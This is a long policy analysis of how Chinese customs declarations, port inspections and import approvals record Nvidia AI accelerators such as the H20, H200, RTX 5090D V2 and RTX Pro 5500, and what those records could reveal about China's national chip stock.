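| Effect of the false declaration | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Makes customs statistics inaccurate | Warning, or 1,000 to 10,000 yuan |
| Disrupts customs supervision | Warning, or 1,000 to 30,000 yuan |
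| Interferes with import licensing | 5% to 30% of the goods' value |
| Causes underpayment of tax | 30% to 200% of the unpaid tax |
| Amounts to smuggling | Confiscation of the goods and illegal gains, with a possible fine |

Pearl Delta, the invented company with 125 servers worth 125 million yuan, could give a false model number that hid the H20s but still declare the full price and pay all the tax. If this harmed only the statistics, the largest fine would be 10,000 yuan, or 0.008% of the servers' value. Even the maximum fine for disrupting supervision, 30,000 yuan, would be trivial. The licensing penalty, which could reach 37.5 million yuan, probably wouldn't apply, because an AI accelerator needs no formal import licence.

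If Pearl Delta had also declared half the true price, it would have avoided about 8.1 million yuan in tax. The fine for underpayment would be between 2.4 million and 16.3 million yuan. If customs treated the false price as smuggling, it could confiscate goods corresponding to the undeclared half of the value, and evasion on this scale could also lead to a criminal case. The guidelines call for heavier punishment when smugglers use hidden compartments.

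The written penalties do far more to protect tax revenue than to keep chip counts accurate. An importer that paid its taxes in full but wrote a misleading description had less to fear from the fine than from officers holding the goods, since a few weeks' delay on 125 million yuan of servers could easily cost more than a 30,000 yuan fine.

A separate article in the General Administration of Customs' 2023 draft would broaden its powers, letting it suspend clearance, or restrict or ban particular goods from particular countries, where national security or development interests required it. These measures would still have to follow other state rules, but they would suit a case like the H20, where officials wanted to keep a product out without publishing a ban. Customs proposed them well before the dispute over that chip.

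### The Tower Research investigation

Tower Research Capital, a New York high-speed trading firm, places its computers as close as possible to an exchange's own. It had installed about $17 million of processors and networking equipment at the Shanghai Futures Exchange, and customs was investigating whether the equipment matched the customs declaration, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling*, which summarises an earlier Financial Times report. Investigators hadn't seized the equipment but had told Tower to keep it in the exchange's server room until they finished.

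The case may have little to do with AI chips. The reports don't identify the processors, and firms like Tower mostly use chips designed or configured for particular trading tasks, because an AI accelerator is too slow to react in millionths of a second. If the "advanced chips" were of that kind, the investigation's only connection to the Nvidia inspections is that the same agency was checking expensive imported electronics more strictly.

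Chinese regulators had been tightening the rules on high-speed trading since a market fall in 2024, which may also explain the timing. People familiar with the business told the Financial Times that firms were getting around the exchange's limits by installing their own servers under the names of approved Chinese brokers. In January 2026, regulators ordered exchanges, including the one in Shanghai, to remove high-speed traders' servers from their data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Metals Sink as China Exchange Told to Rip Out High-Speed Servers* (2026). Financial regulators may therefore have wanted Tower's machines examined regardless of customs officials' views on Nvidia. The Financial Times described the case as part of the new wave of import controls but did not say who had made that connection.

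The case shows that customs can trace a declaration to equipment running in a data centre. The form had no serial numbers, so investigators presumably had to compare the machines with descriptions, invoices and Tower's own records. They had to check $17 million of equipment in one room at one company. The H20s that Nvidia shipped in 2024 were worth roughly 700 times as much and went to many buyers, often through server makers and distributors.

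### Enforcing a purchasing policy or learning what was in the country

The inspections look mostly like an attempt to enforce a purchasing policy. All three of the newspaper's sources gave that as the original aim, and the checks began around the time of the Cyberspace Administration's September instruction. The first targets also fit that aim, because they were two models whose sales Nvidia and its customers could document. A government mainly worried about unknown chips would have started with the H100s and B200s that smugglers were bringing in by the thousand.

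Buyers already had orders to cancel, but the Cyberspace Administration has the most power over internet companies, and server makers, distributors and trading firms import many of the chips. Customs deals with all of these companies, so port inspections could cover importers that the orders might not have stopped. A distributor, for example, might have kept bringing in H20s for smaller customers, or stored some in the hope that the policy would change.

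Officers can't have had many new H20s to stop, because the $60 million of licensed sales after August 2025 amounts to roughly 5,000 chips at the 2024 price. Either the instructions to buyers were already working, or the checks were mainly meant to keep buyers from defying those instructions. Both would also explain why officers might soon have turned to smuggled high-end chips, which were far more numerous.

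Two people described a review of past declarations, which is the evidence that officials wanted to learn about chips already in China. Port inspections can't provide that information because they cover only arriving goods, but old declarations can. Correcting the false ones would be a sensible step in any count of those chips. If an auditor established that a shipment of "adapters" was really 200 H100s, the government would know about 200 more accelerators.

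But a simpler explanation for the review is that officers were looking for past offenders. Customs chooses which shipments to inspect partly by a company's record, so knowing who had made false declarations would help officers catch later ones. They may also have been looking for unpaid tax. The newspaper's sources described the work as a search for offenders. An official trying to count chips would also need the truthful declarations, the number of accelerators in each server and their current location. None of the sources mentioned officers asking about these.

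This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because an analyst in Beijing could add up the truthful declarations from the customs database without visiting a port or contacting a company. Importers, who are the people most likely to talk to a foreign newspaper, would never hear about it. The October story is therefore poor evidence about office work of this kind, though it is good evidence about what officers did in public places.

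The dates of the declarations under review would help show why officials were reviewing them, but the Financial Times didn't report how far back they went. By October 2025, customs could generally no longer fine companies for newly discovered false declarations about A800s or H800s. If officials were reviewing those declarations, they probably wanted information or tax more than punishment. If they were reviewing declarations from 2024 and 2025, ordinary enforcement would be enough to explain it.

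Customs was also encouraging companies to report their own mistakes. On 10 September 2025, the General Administration of Customs asked for comments on new rules for voluntary disclosure of violations. The stated purpose was to support foreign trade, and customs had run such a scheme for years, so the timing is probably a coincidence. But the penalty guidelines already spared a company punishment if it reported a false entry that had affected only the statistics, corrected it promptly and had caused no harm. A chip importer that had paid its tax but described its goods vaguely could therefore have corrected the entry without being penalised, and customs would have learned what was in the shipment.

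However, the checks may have made later records less reliable. An honest entry could now get the goods held at the port, while the fine for a false description stayed very small as long as the importer paid the tax. Importers who still wanted to import Nvidia's chips therefore had a reason to leave the model name off the form.

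## The H200: blocked at customs, then admitted in small batches

In January 2026, the same week the US government opened the way for H200 sales to China, Chinese customs began blocking the chip. Chinese officials later allowed a few large companies to import about 10,000 H200s each, while far more reportedly remained in Hong Kong. Beijing probably has good records of the H200s it approved, but its limits also gave everyone else a stronger reason to hide the chip from customs.

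### From the January order to the November halt

Chinese customs told customs agents, the brokers who file declarations for importers, that the H200 could not enter China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard that cites three people briefed on the matter. On 13 January, officials also called in Chinese technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One person described the wording as "so severe that it is basically a ban for now".

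The officials gave no reasons and didn't say whether the ban was formal or temporary. Reuters couldn't establish whether it covered existing orders. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Officials were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development.

The order to brokers could stop a shipment without leaving a record in the customs database, because a broker who knows that customs will refuse a chip has no reason to file a declaration. Port inspections, like those of the previous autumn, can only stop goods that have arrived.

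Three people told the South China Morning Post that customs officials were already holding H200s at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Nvidia received its first US licences for the H200 only in February, so any at the border in January had presumably been shipped without one. If officers knew what they were holding, either the importers had declared the chips truthfully or someone had opened the boxes.

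That would be a rare reported case of Chinese customs seeing chips that American officials would call smuggled. But the account is second-hand, and "holding chips at the border" could loosely describe orders that had stalled somewhere else.

By March, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal were reporting that China had approved imports, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*. Nvidia, which had stopped making the H200 because of the effective ban, restarted production. But in May Reuters found that no deliveries had taken place, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

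In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could expect permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a report by The Information that AsiaOne summarises. The officials wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) called this a middle course that would ease the shortage of training chips while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

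The first sizeable deliveries became public in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November, "several" large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more chips were reportedly in Hong Kong. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping.

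### Why a US licence wasn't enough

Chinese customs can still turn away chips that have a US export licence, because the licence has no force in Chinese law. Exporting the chips without that licence remains illegal in the United States even if China has approved the import.

An H200 needs approval from both governments to enter mainland China legally. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings it into the United States, where it is independently tested and the US government collects its 25% as a tariff. Nvidia then needs a US licence to send the chip to Hong Kong or the mainland. China requires its own approval only when the chip enters the mainland, whether from Hong Kong or anywhere else. A buyer with a US licence but no Chinese approval can therefore get its chips as far as a Hong Kong warehouse.

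For each company, the number that can legally enter the mainland is the smaller of the two allowances:

legal mainland imports = min(US licence, Chinese approval)

ByteDance had a US licence for 75,000 Nvidia chips by May, and in August the Financial Times put the company's allowance at up to 100,000. Chinese officials had let in about 10,000, so a larger US licence would not have increased imports.

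China can also admit chips that were exported in violation of US law. Chinese officials told DeepSeek, among other companies, to expect approval, but news accounts of the US licences don't name it as a buyer. Those accounts don't say who was licensed to buy many of the chips, so DeepSeek may still have had a licence. If it didn't, Chinese approval would have allowed it to declare H200s openly in Shenzhen even though the seller had broken US law by sending them.

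The country fields on the Chinese declaration might also help distinguish licensed chips from others. A licensed H200 should have passed through the United States, while a diverted one may have come straight from a server maker in Taiwan or a data centre in Malaysia. But a sale in Hong Kong would hide the stop in the United States, so an officer couldn't rely on these fields.

### How buyers apply, and who decides

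The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, must approve each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware. This is the most specific public statement of who decides, but other agencies clearly take part. Customs issued the January order, and the industry ministry may have a say because it promotes Chinese chipmakers.

The Chinese government has published no application form, criteria or list of approved buyers. What outsiders know about the process comes from people at the companies:

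- A buyer has to explain why it needs the Nvidia chip instead of a Chinese one, as The Information reported and Feng repeats.
- The chips should be for training. In January officials had mentioned special circumstances, such as research with universities.
- Approvals are for limited quantities, and regulators have told companies they can ship the rest of their US allowance to Hong Kong.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) calls these approvals "licenses", but they probably aren't formal import licences, which China doesn't require for processors.

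Customs must still have some way of recognising an approved shipment. Once brokers had heard that the H200 could not enter, officers needed a list, a letter or a phone call to know that ByteDance's 10,000 chips were an exception. At least two agencies therefore probably hold some record of each approved purchase. No public source describes these records, which could be anything from a database to a folder of stamped letters.

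The system also seems to have been slow. Approvals reported in March had led to no deliveries by May. In mid-August, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners were still only telling Chinese customers that they could start buying again.

### What the US licences covered

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) released normally confidential US licence records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved about a quarter of them. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868.

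The total of 879,868 chips includes some made by AMD, whose MI325X is roughly equivalent to the H200. Counting all of them as H200s would considerably overstate Nvidia's share. The table lists the buyers named in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
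| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None named |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None named |
| BYD | 4,000 | None named |
| DiDi | None named | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None named | 75,000 |
| Total for these buyers | 272,000 | 300,000 |

That leaves about 308,000 chips for other buyers, such as the online retailer JD.com. Nvidia's share would range from 272,000 chips if none of those were Nvidia's to about 580,000 if all of them were.

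The repeated figure of 75,000 looks like a cap. PC Gamer had reported in March that the US government might limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, including AMD's. ByteDance and Tencent each received twice that number by using two legal entities, so either the cap applied to each entity or the government dropped the plan to count Nvidia's and AMD's chips together. Alibaba asked for 950,000 and received 75,000, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD received everything they had asked for, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian trade report based on Bloomberg.

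The Commerce Department's tables, dated 11 May, mark the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped". They show what Nvidia and AMD were allowed to send, but neither company had sent anything yet. Even Chris McGuire, a former US official, confused approvals with shipments when he complained that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. That percentage is correct for licences, but nobody has published one for shipments.

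### How the counts fit together

The public figures for 2026 measure different stages of the journey, and some are hard to reconcile.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 879,868 | 11 May | Nvidia and AMD chips that the US licensed for Chinese buyers |
| "Very few" | 14 July | H200s and equivalents shipped under US licences to the mainland and Hong Kong |
| About 20,000 | Mid-August | H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received in the mainland |
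| $2.4 billion | Quarter to 25 October | Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China |
| About 600,000 | Early November | H200s in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland |
| "Several" times 10,000 | Early November | H200s that large internet companies had obtained |

The description "very few" comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who told Congress that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026), published a day after Quaggin's article, also described deliveries as negligible, even though more buyers were getting licences. Kessler was counting only licensed shipments, so his statement does not cover smuggled chips.

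The sales figure, which Nvidia's interim chief executive gave on the November earnings call and a Reuters report on AsiaOne carried, is the firmest number in the table after the licences. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. ServerNews puts those sales at 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, up from 1% in the quarter before. If data-centre revenue was no higher in that earlier quarter, H200 sales then were at most $1.1 billion, or about 40,000 chips. (This could be consistent with Kessler's "trivial" if Nvidia shipped most of them in the last days of July, or if Kessler thought 40,000 trivial next to 880,000 licences.)

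Nvidia therefore seems to have sold no more than about 130,000 H200s to China under licence. It seems unlikely that 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, because at $27,000 each they would be worth $16 billion, more than four times what Nvidia had booked in the two quarters combined.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of them. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s in August, built largely for Chinese customers. Buyers had paid for up to 100,000 more but couldn't bring them into the mainland, so the total was close to 600,000. If this explanation is right, the Hong Kong stock is mostly unsold inventory. Nvidia could still send it to customers elsewhere if the US government agreed, so it would be premature to count those chips as China's.

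This explanation has a problem too, because Nvidia may not have had licences for 600,000 chips. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia would presumably have needed permission to store chips there for mainland buyers, and by May it had licences for at most 580,000. Later licences could have covered the rest, and the Financial Times' figure of up to 100,000 per company, compared with 75,000 in the May tables, suggests there were some. But the 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous people, who may have counted chips that were meant for Hong Kong but hadn't arrived.

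Few of these chips can have been running in Hong Kong, which is short of electricity for data centres. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Between 30,000 and 100,000 H200s probably reached the mainland with approval. Both figures assume 10,000 chips per company. The lower one takes "several" companies to mean three, and the upper one counts all of the roughly ten companies that had US licences in May. Both are well under the 200,000 that Chinese officials were reportedly ready to allow, and both fit within Nvidia's sales. Chinese customs should know the exact number, because each shipment needed a declaration and approved importers could declare the chips openly.

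### Intermediaries and prices

Buyers who couldn't get approval, or couldn't get enough of it, turned to resellers. Within days of the January order, companies with an "urgent need" for H200s were contacting resellers. Reuters' sources said in November that intermediaries had brought in small quantities.

Intermediaries also appear in the official channel. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House committee, said that Nvidia's licence applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he described as fake and as suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. According to the committee, Nvidia's and AMD's applications all rated the risk of diversion as "low".

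Mast did not establish that the Commerce Department had approved sales through either firm, or that any chips were diverted. Nvidia told the Washington Examiner that its limited shipments were legal and authorised. But if a company with an empty office did handle licensed chips, the name on the US licence and the seller or importer on the Chinese form could be of little use in finding them.

Prices for H200 servers rose sharply over the year, though the figures come from different kinds of transaction.

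| Date | What the price was for | Price | Per H200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Eight-chip server, black market | About $330,000 (2.3 million yuan) | 290,000 yuan |
| 21 October 2026 | Two cards, university procurement result | 874,700 yuan | 437,350 yuan |
| End of October 2026 | Eight-chip server, offer in the mainland | More than 6 million yuan | More than 750,000 yuan |

The January price was about 50% above Nvidia's list price for China. The October offer was about three times the price of a year earlier, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. It was an asking price, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) points out that it doesn't confirm that anyone paid it. The university's price, more than 40% lower per chip, is better evidence of what a buyer had agreed to pay. A server includes other expensive parts, and the university may have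 bought a different version of the H200, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that 6 million yuan was near the top of the market.

The January order can't explain the whole increase. The black-market price was only about 2.3 million yuan just after the order, and most of the rise came later, while Beijing was loosening its limits. Demand for computing power was growing quickly, and American prosecutors had broken up some of the largest smuggling networks. Sellers were also asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't license for China. In mid-2025, they had asked 3 million to 3.5 million for eight Blackwell B200s. If the machines are comparable, Blackwell prices rose even faster than H200 prices, which suggests that Beijing's treatment of the H200 wasn't the only cause.

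The same shortage should have raised prices for older accelerators such as the A100, since buyers who can't afford one chip will look at the next best. The reports give figures only for the H200 and Blackwell, so the size of any increase is unknown.

### Better records of approved chips, and more reason to hide the rest

When Beijing has approved an H200 purchase, the government should know more than the customs declaration shows. Before the chips arrive, the buyer tells the planning commission how many it wants and what they are for. Officials therefore know that ByteDance asked for 10,000 chips even if the customs form names only a server maker such as Lenovo. They can also compare the approval with the declaration and notice if 12,000 arrive.

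The approval still records only what a company said it would do. It doesn't show which data centre the chips end up in, and there is no public sign that officials check on them afterwards. Approved buyers have a reason to resell, because they pay Nvidia roughly 190,000 yuan for a chip that might fetch two to four times as much on the mainland market. ByteDance is unlikely to resell chips it badly needs and risk its next approval. A small research institute with a few servers might be tempted, and officials would have trouble proving where a resold chip came from because the import form doesn't include serial numbers.

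Approved H200s are also few compared with the rest. If 100,000 have arrived, that is about 7% of the H20s Nvidia shipped from the start of 2024 to April 2025. But each H200 does the training work of six or seven H20s, so a government that cares about training capacity would learn quite a lot from a fairly short list of approvals.

Outside that list, the limits probably made the records less reliable. The port inspections had already given importers a reason to leave Nvidia's model names off customs forms, and after January, importers who declared an H200 could lose the whole shipment. If the importer pays the tax, the maximum fine for a false description is only 0.5% of the price of a 6-million-yuan server. The tax on such a server has also risen to 780,000 yuan, giving small dealers who can't deduct it another reason to avoid customs.

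How much information the government loses depends on what importers do instead. If they declare an H200 as an H100, the total number of accelerators is still right and only the mix of models is wrong. If they write "adapter" on the declaration or hide the chips in a vehicle, the chips are missing from the count.

Nobody has published evidence on which of these options importers chose. One detail from January suggests that many had been bringing chips through customs until then. Tom's Hardware attributed the patchy supply of black-market H200s to closer scrutiny by Chinese customs. If smugglers had been hiding all their chips from customs from the start, an order to brokers would have made little difference to them. This is only a hint, because resellers have an interest in blaming shortages on the authorities.

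Refused buyers could also avoid smuggling by renting chips abroad, buying Chinese ones, or ordering cards that US rules allow, as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did with the RTX Pro 5500. These options were most practical for large companies. Case-by-case approval added the most detail about those companies, which the government already knew best because officials can summon them and ask what they own. Chips held by the small firms and dealers that relied on the black market would be the hardest for the government to find by other means.

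## The import ban on a gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2

On 15 May 2026, while Beijing was still keeping out the H200, Chinese customs added Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 gaming card to a list of goods banned at customs checkpoints. Nvidia had designed the card for the Chinese market, and AI developers who couldn't get data-centre chips had been buying it as a substitute. The ban shows that customs can single out one model among similar graphics cards, at least when importers declare it truthfully. But companies in China were reportedly adding memory to the cards, so the declared model no longer fully described the hardware.

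### What customs told importers and card makers

The Financial Times reported the listing on 19 May, according to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* says the newspaper cited two people and a document confirming that customs had added the card to the list. Neither customs nor Nvidia answered the newspaper's questions.

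Mujtaba's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2* quotes a report from HKEPC, a Hong Kong computer hardware site with its own sources in the trade. According to the report, customs had told Chinese card makers that it would not approve the RTX 5090D V2, and had told logistics companies that it would not issue import permits for it. The card makers didn't know why, and Nvidia had no warning. Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* credits HKEPC with reporting the ban first, so its account isn't a repeat of the Financial Times story. The ban is therefore better supported than the port inspections of autumn 2025, which other outlets knew about only from the Financial Times.

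"Import permit" probably means customs clearance here, because graphics cards don't appear to need a formal import licence. HKEPC's statement that customs would not approve the card "for processing" could refer to the import paperwork, or to factories in China that assemble graphics cards from imported parts. Such a factory would import the bare processor and declare it under the chip's own name, so a search for "RTX 5090D V2" would not find it.

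### Why AI developers bought a gaming card

The table compares the card with the two it descends from, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended market | Worldwide, except China | China | China |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bus | 512 bits | 512 bits | 384 bits |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s |
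| Peak AI speed, trillion operations per second | 3,352 | 2,375 | 2,375 |

Nvidia limited the AI speed of the RTX 5090D to comply with US rules, but the US government stopped its sale anyway in 2025. For the V2, Nvidia also narrowed the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory, from 512 bits to 384. Each memory chip uses 32 of those bits and holds 2 GB, so the V2 has 12 chips and 24 GB of memory, down from 16 chips and 32 GB.

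The V2 was still fast, performing about 590 trillion operations per second in ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, twice as many as the H20. Nvidia's headline speed for the card applies to 4-bit arithmetic with a shortcut for skipping zeros. The V2's weakness is memory, since the H20 has at least four times as much and can read it about three times as fast.

Chinese developers and research labs used the card to train small language models and run finished ones, according to *China blacklisted another Nvidia gaming chip during Huang's visit*, Zakomoldina's summary of the Financial Times report. Hobbyists also ran open models on it at home, according to Asia Times. Peddie argues that the card's memory limits make it unsuitable for serious AI work. That is fair for training large models, which need far more memory and fast connections between chips, but not for small models that fit on one card.

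Customs gave no reason for the ban. A card maker told HKEPC that banning a card with locked AI speed wouldn't help Chinese chipmakers, and guessed that the government found the downgraded product insulting. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times thought Beijing was closing a back channel to Nvidia's Blackwell technology. The columnist's explanation fits the list better, since the other two chips known to be on it are data-centre accelerators. Four months later, the industry ministry was reportedly willing to admit another Nvidia card built to stay within US limits, which is also hard to reconcile with the card maker's guess.

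### What customs can do with a model name

According to Peddie, the ban covers only the RTX 5090D V2. Chinese shops could still sell the slower RTX 5080, which almost certainly has the same commodity code, so customs can't enforce the ban by code alone. Officers, or software that checks declarations, have to look at the model in the description of the goods.

A customs analyst could use the same entries to count past imports by adding up the quantities of RTX 5090D V2 cards declared between August 2025 and 15 May 2026.

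Counting imports of the card is harder than blocking them. Several companies make versions under their own brands, and importers may declare it as "RTX 5090 D v2", "RTX5090D 24G" or a brand name. An officer who is unsure about a shipment can ask the importer or open a box, but an analyst has to find every name used in months of old declarations and will undercount if they miss any.

As with the H200, the ban also gave importers a reason to hide the model name. Declared imports of the RTX 5090D V2 should therefore fall to almost zero even if dealers keep bringing the cards in, perhaps declared as RTX 5080s.

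Nvidia made the RTX 5090D V2 only for China, and both HKEPC and Peddie reported that there was no legal market for it elsewhere, so any cards still in Hong Kong or at a foreign factory on 15 May had lost their only legal buyers. Mujtaba suggests that dealers might smuggle them to other countries or sell them directly to AI firms, but there are no figures for how many cards were left or where they went.

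### An unpublished list with three known entries

Customs had published no formal notice of the ban by late May, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*. The list doesn't appear to be public. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, records the measure as "reportedly" in force and dates it to 20 May, by which time the ban had already been reported.

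According to Zakomoldina, the Financial Times reported that the H20 and H200 were already on the list. These two and the RTX 5090D V2 are the only publicly known entries. It isn't clear when customs added the H20 and H200, or whether the document the newspaper saw was the full list or just a notice about one card.

The list evidently doesn't keep out every chip on it. By early November, China had let in some H200s, according to three people quoted in the Reuters story on AsiaOne, so customs must have either removed the H200 from the list or made exceptions for approved buyers.

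It is unclear whether the H100 and B200 are also on the list. US rules barred both from China for most of the period, so Beijing had less need to tell companies not to order them. If customs never listed them, an importer could perhaps still bring in a smuggled B200 by declaring it truthfully, while customs turned away a legal gaming card. But customs had reportedly extended its port checks to all advanced chips in 2025, so officers may have been stopping the H100 and B200 even if they weren't listed.

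The list would be a poor starting point for an inventory of AI chips because it includes products that officials want to keep out and omits models that they still allow or that Nvidia no longer sells.

### Cards altered after import

Many AI firms were refitting RTX 5090D V2s with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount, according to Mujtaba. The article cites unnamed reports and doesn't say how many cards were altered, so it is weak evidence for how common the practice was. But the alteration is plausible because Chinese workshops had already done the same with the older RTX 4090 gaming card.

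Workshops usually modify the RTX 4090 by moving its processor to a new circuit board with memory chips on both sides, so that two chips share each connection that used to serve one. On the V2's 384-bit bus, that would allow 24 chips of 2 GB each, or 48 GB. The processor is no faster than before, and the memory bandwidth stays about the same.

The extra memory matters because a model has to fit on the card to run well:

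memory for the model = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) needs 30 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. It doesn't fit on the card as Nvidia sold it, but it fits on the altered card with 18 GB left for the text being processed. A company using the original cards would have to split the model between two of them or compress it further.

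Suppose an importer truthfully declared 1,000 of these cards in January 2026, and a workshop in Shenzhen doubled the memory on each from 24 GB to 48 GB in March. Customs records would still show the correct number of cards and the correct processor. But anyone calculating the total memory from the declared card model would get 24,000 GB instead of 48,000 GB, and would underestimate the size of the AI models the cards can run. No customs form covers the alteration, because it happens inside China. The additional memory chips may have their own import declaration, but nothing would connect it to the cards.

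Moving the processor to a new board would also make serial numbers less useful. The original board or box bearing the number might be thrown away while the processor stayed in use under a different label. Even if customs started collecting serial numbers at the border, inspectors might not find those numbers on altered cards in a data centre.

### Orders for millions of RTX Pro 5500s

In September 2026, Nvidia unveiled a much larger card, the RTX Pro 5500, which uses Blackwell technology, has 84 GB of memory and is sold for professional workstations. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). As with the H20, the orders far exceed what Nvidia is likely to deliver.

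| Number of cards | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| More than 3 million | Orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |
| More than 6 million | Orders from all Chinese customers |
| At most 3 million | Nvidia's possible production for the whole world in 2027 |
| Some tens of thousands | Expected deliveries to Chinese customers from November 2026 to early 2027 |
| Up to 700,000 | Possible deliveries by the end of 2027 |

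The delivery figures come from a Bloomberg report of 4 November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* gives the number for the coming months, and Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives the 700,000, which was one large buyer's internal projection. Reuters' source had said that Nvidia might fill 5% to 10% of orders, which is consistent with Bloomberg's 1% because the Bloomberg figure covers only about four months. Buyers who expect a shortage tend to order more than they need, so even the 6 million may exaggerate demand.

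Named companies have documented some of the demand. Tansun Technology, listed in Shenzhen, disclosed an order for 20,000 cards and warned that shortages or foreign restrictions could delay or reduce it, according to Kwon's *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026). Weimob, which provides software for online shops, plans to build a computing cluster with about 5,000 cards and rent out spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

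Beijing seems inclined to let the cards in. The Information reported that the industry ministry had asked companies how many they wanted and for what purpose, and had told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to a summary in ChinaTechNews.com's *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Reuters couldn't immediately verify this. By early December there were no public reports of formal approval or of any cards clearing Chinese customs. That isn't surprising, because Nvidia had promised only samples for December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*).

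If the cards arrive, a count that includes only data-centre chips would miss a lot of computing power. Nvidia calls the RTX Pro 5500 a workstation card, but the large buyers want it mainly for inference, and Weimob's cluster would ordinarily count as data-centre use. Deliveries of 700,000 cards would equal about half the number of H20s Nvidia shipped from early 2024 to April 2025.

Counting each card as an H200 would overstate the total computing power. The general US licensing threshold is a total processing performance of 4,800, compared with about 15,800 for the H200. The RTX Pro 5500 is presumably below the threshold, which would give it at most 30% of the H200's peak speed. On that assumption, 700,000 cards would have the combined peak speed of no more than 210,000 H200s, which is still about as many H200s as Chinese officials were reportedly considering approving in 2026.

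## What customs records could tell Beijing about the national stock of chips

Chinese customs could probably count most of the AI accelerators that importers declared up to the end of 2025. That count would miss many of the chips in the country, because some importers hid theirs and Chinese companies make their own. Outside estimates suggest China had the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025. Customs records might leave out a third to more than half of that computing power.

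### What goes into the count

The number of accelerators in mainland China on a given date is a running total:

stock = declared imports + undeclared imports + domestic production − re-exports − chips retired or broken

Customs has records of declared imports and re-exports, since exporters file forms too. It knows about undeclared imports only when officers catch them. Finished Chinese-made accelerators don't pass through customs on their way to Chinese buyers, so the government would have to get the number of those chips from the manufacturers.

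Domestic production could be a substantial part of the AI computing power China adds in a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but Huawei sells mostly to China, while Nvidia sells worldwide.

Customs records don't show when an imported chip fails or goes out of use, so import totals can overstate the number of working chips. Assuming 5% of chips are lost this way each year, a batch from early 2023 would have shrunk by about 14% after three years, while the import record stayed the same. Repairs could also lead an analyst to overstate the stock, because a chip sent abroad for repair enters China twice and would be counted twice if its return were treated as a new import.

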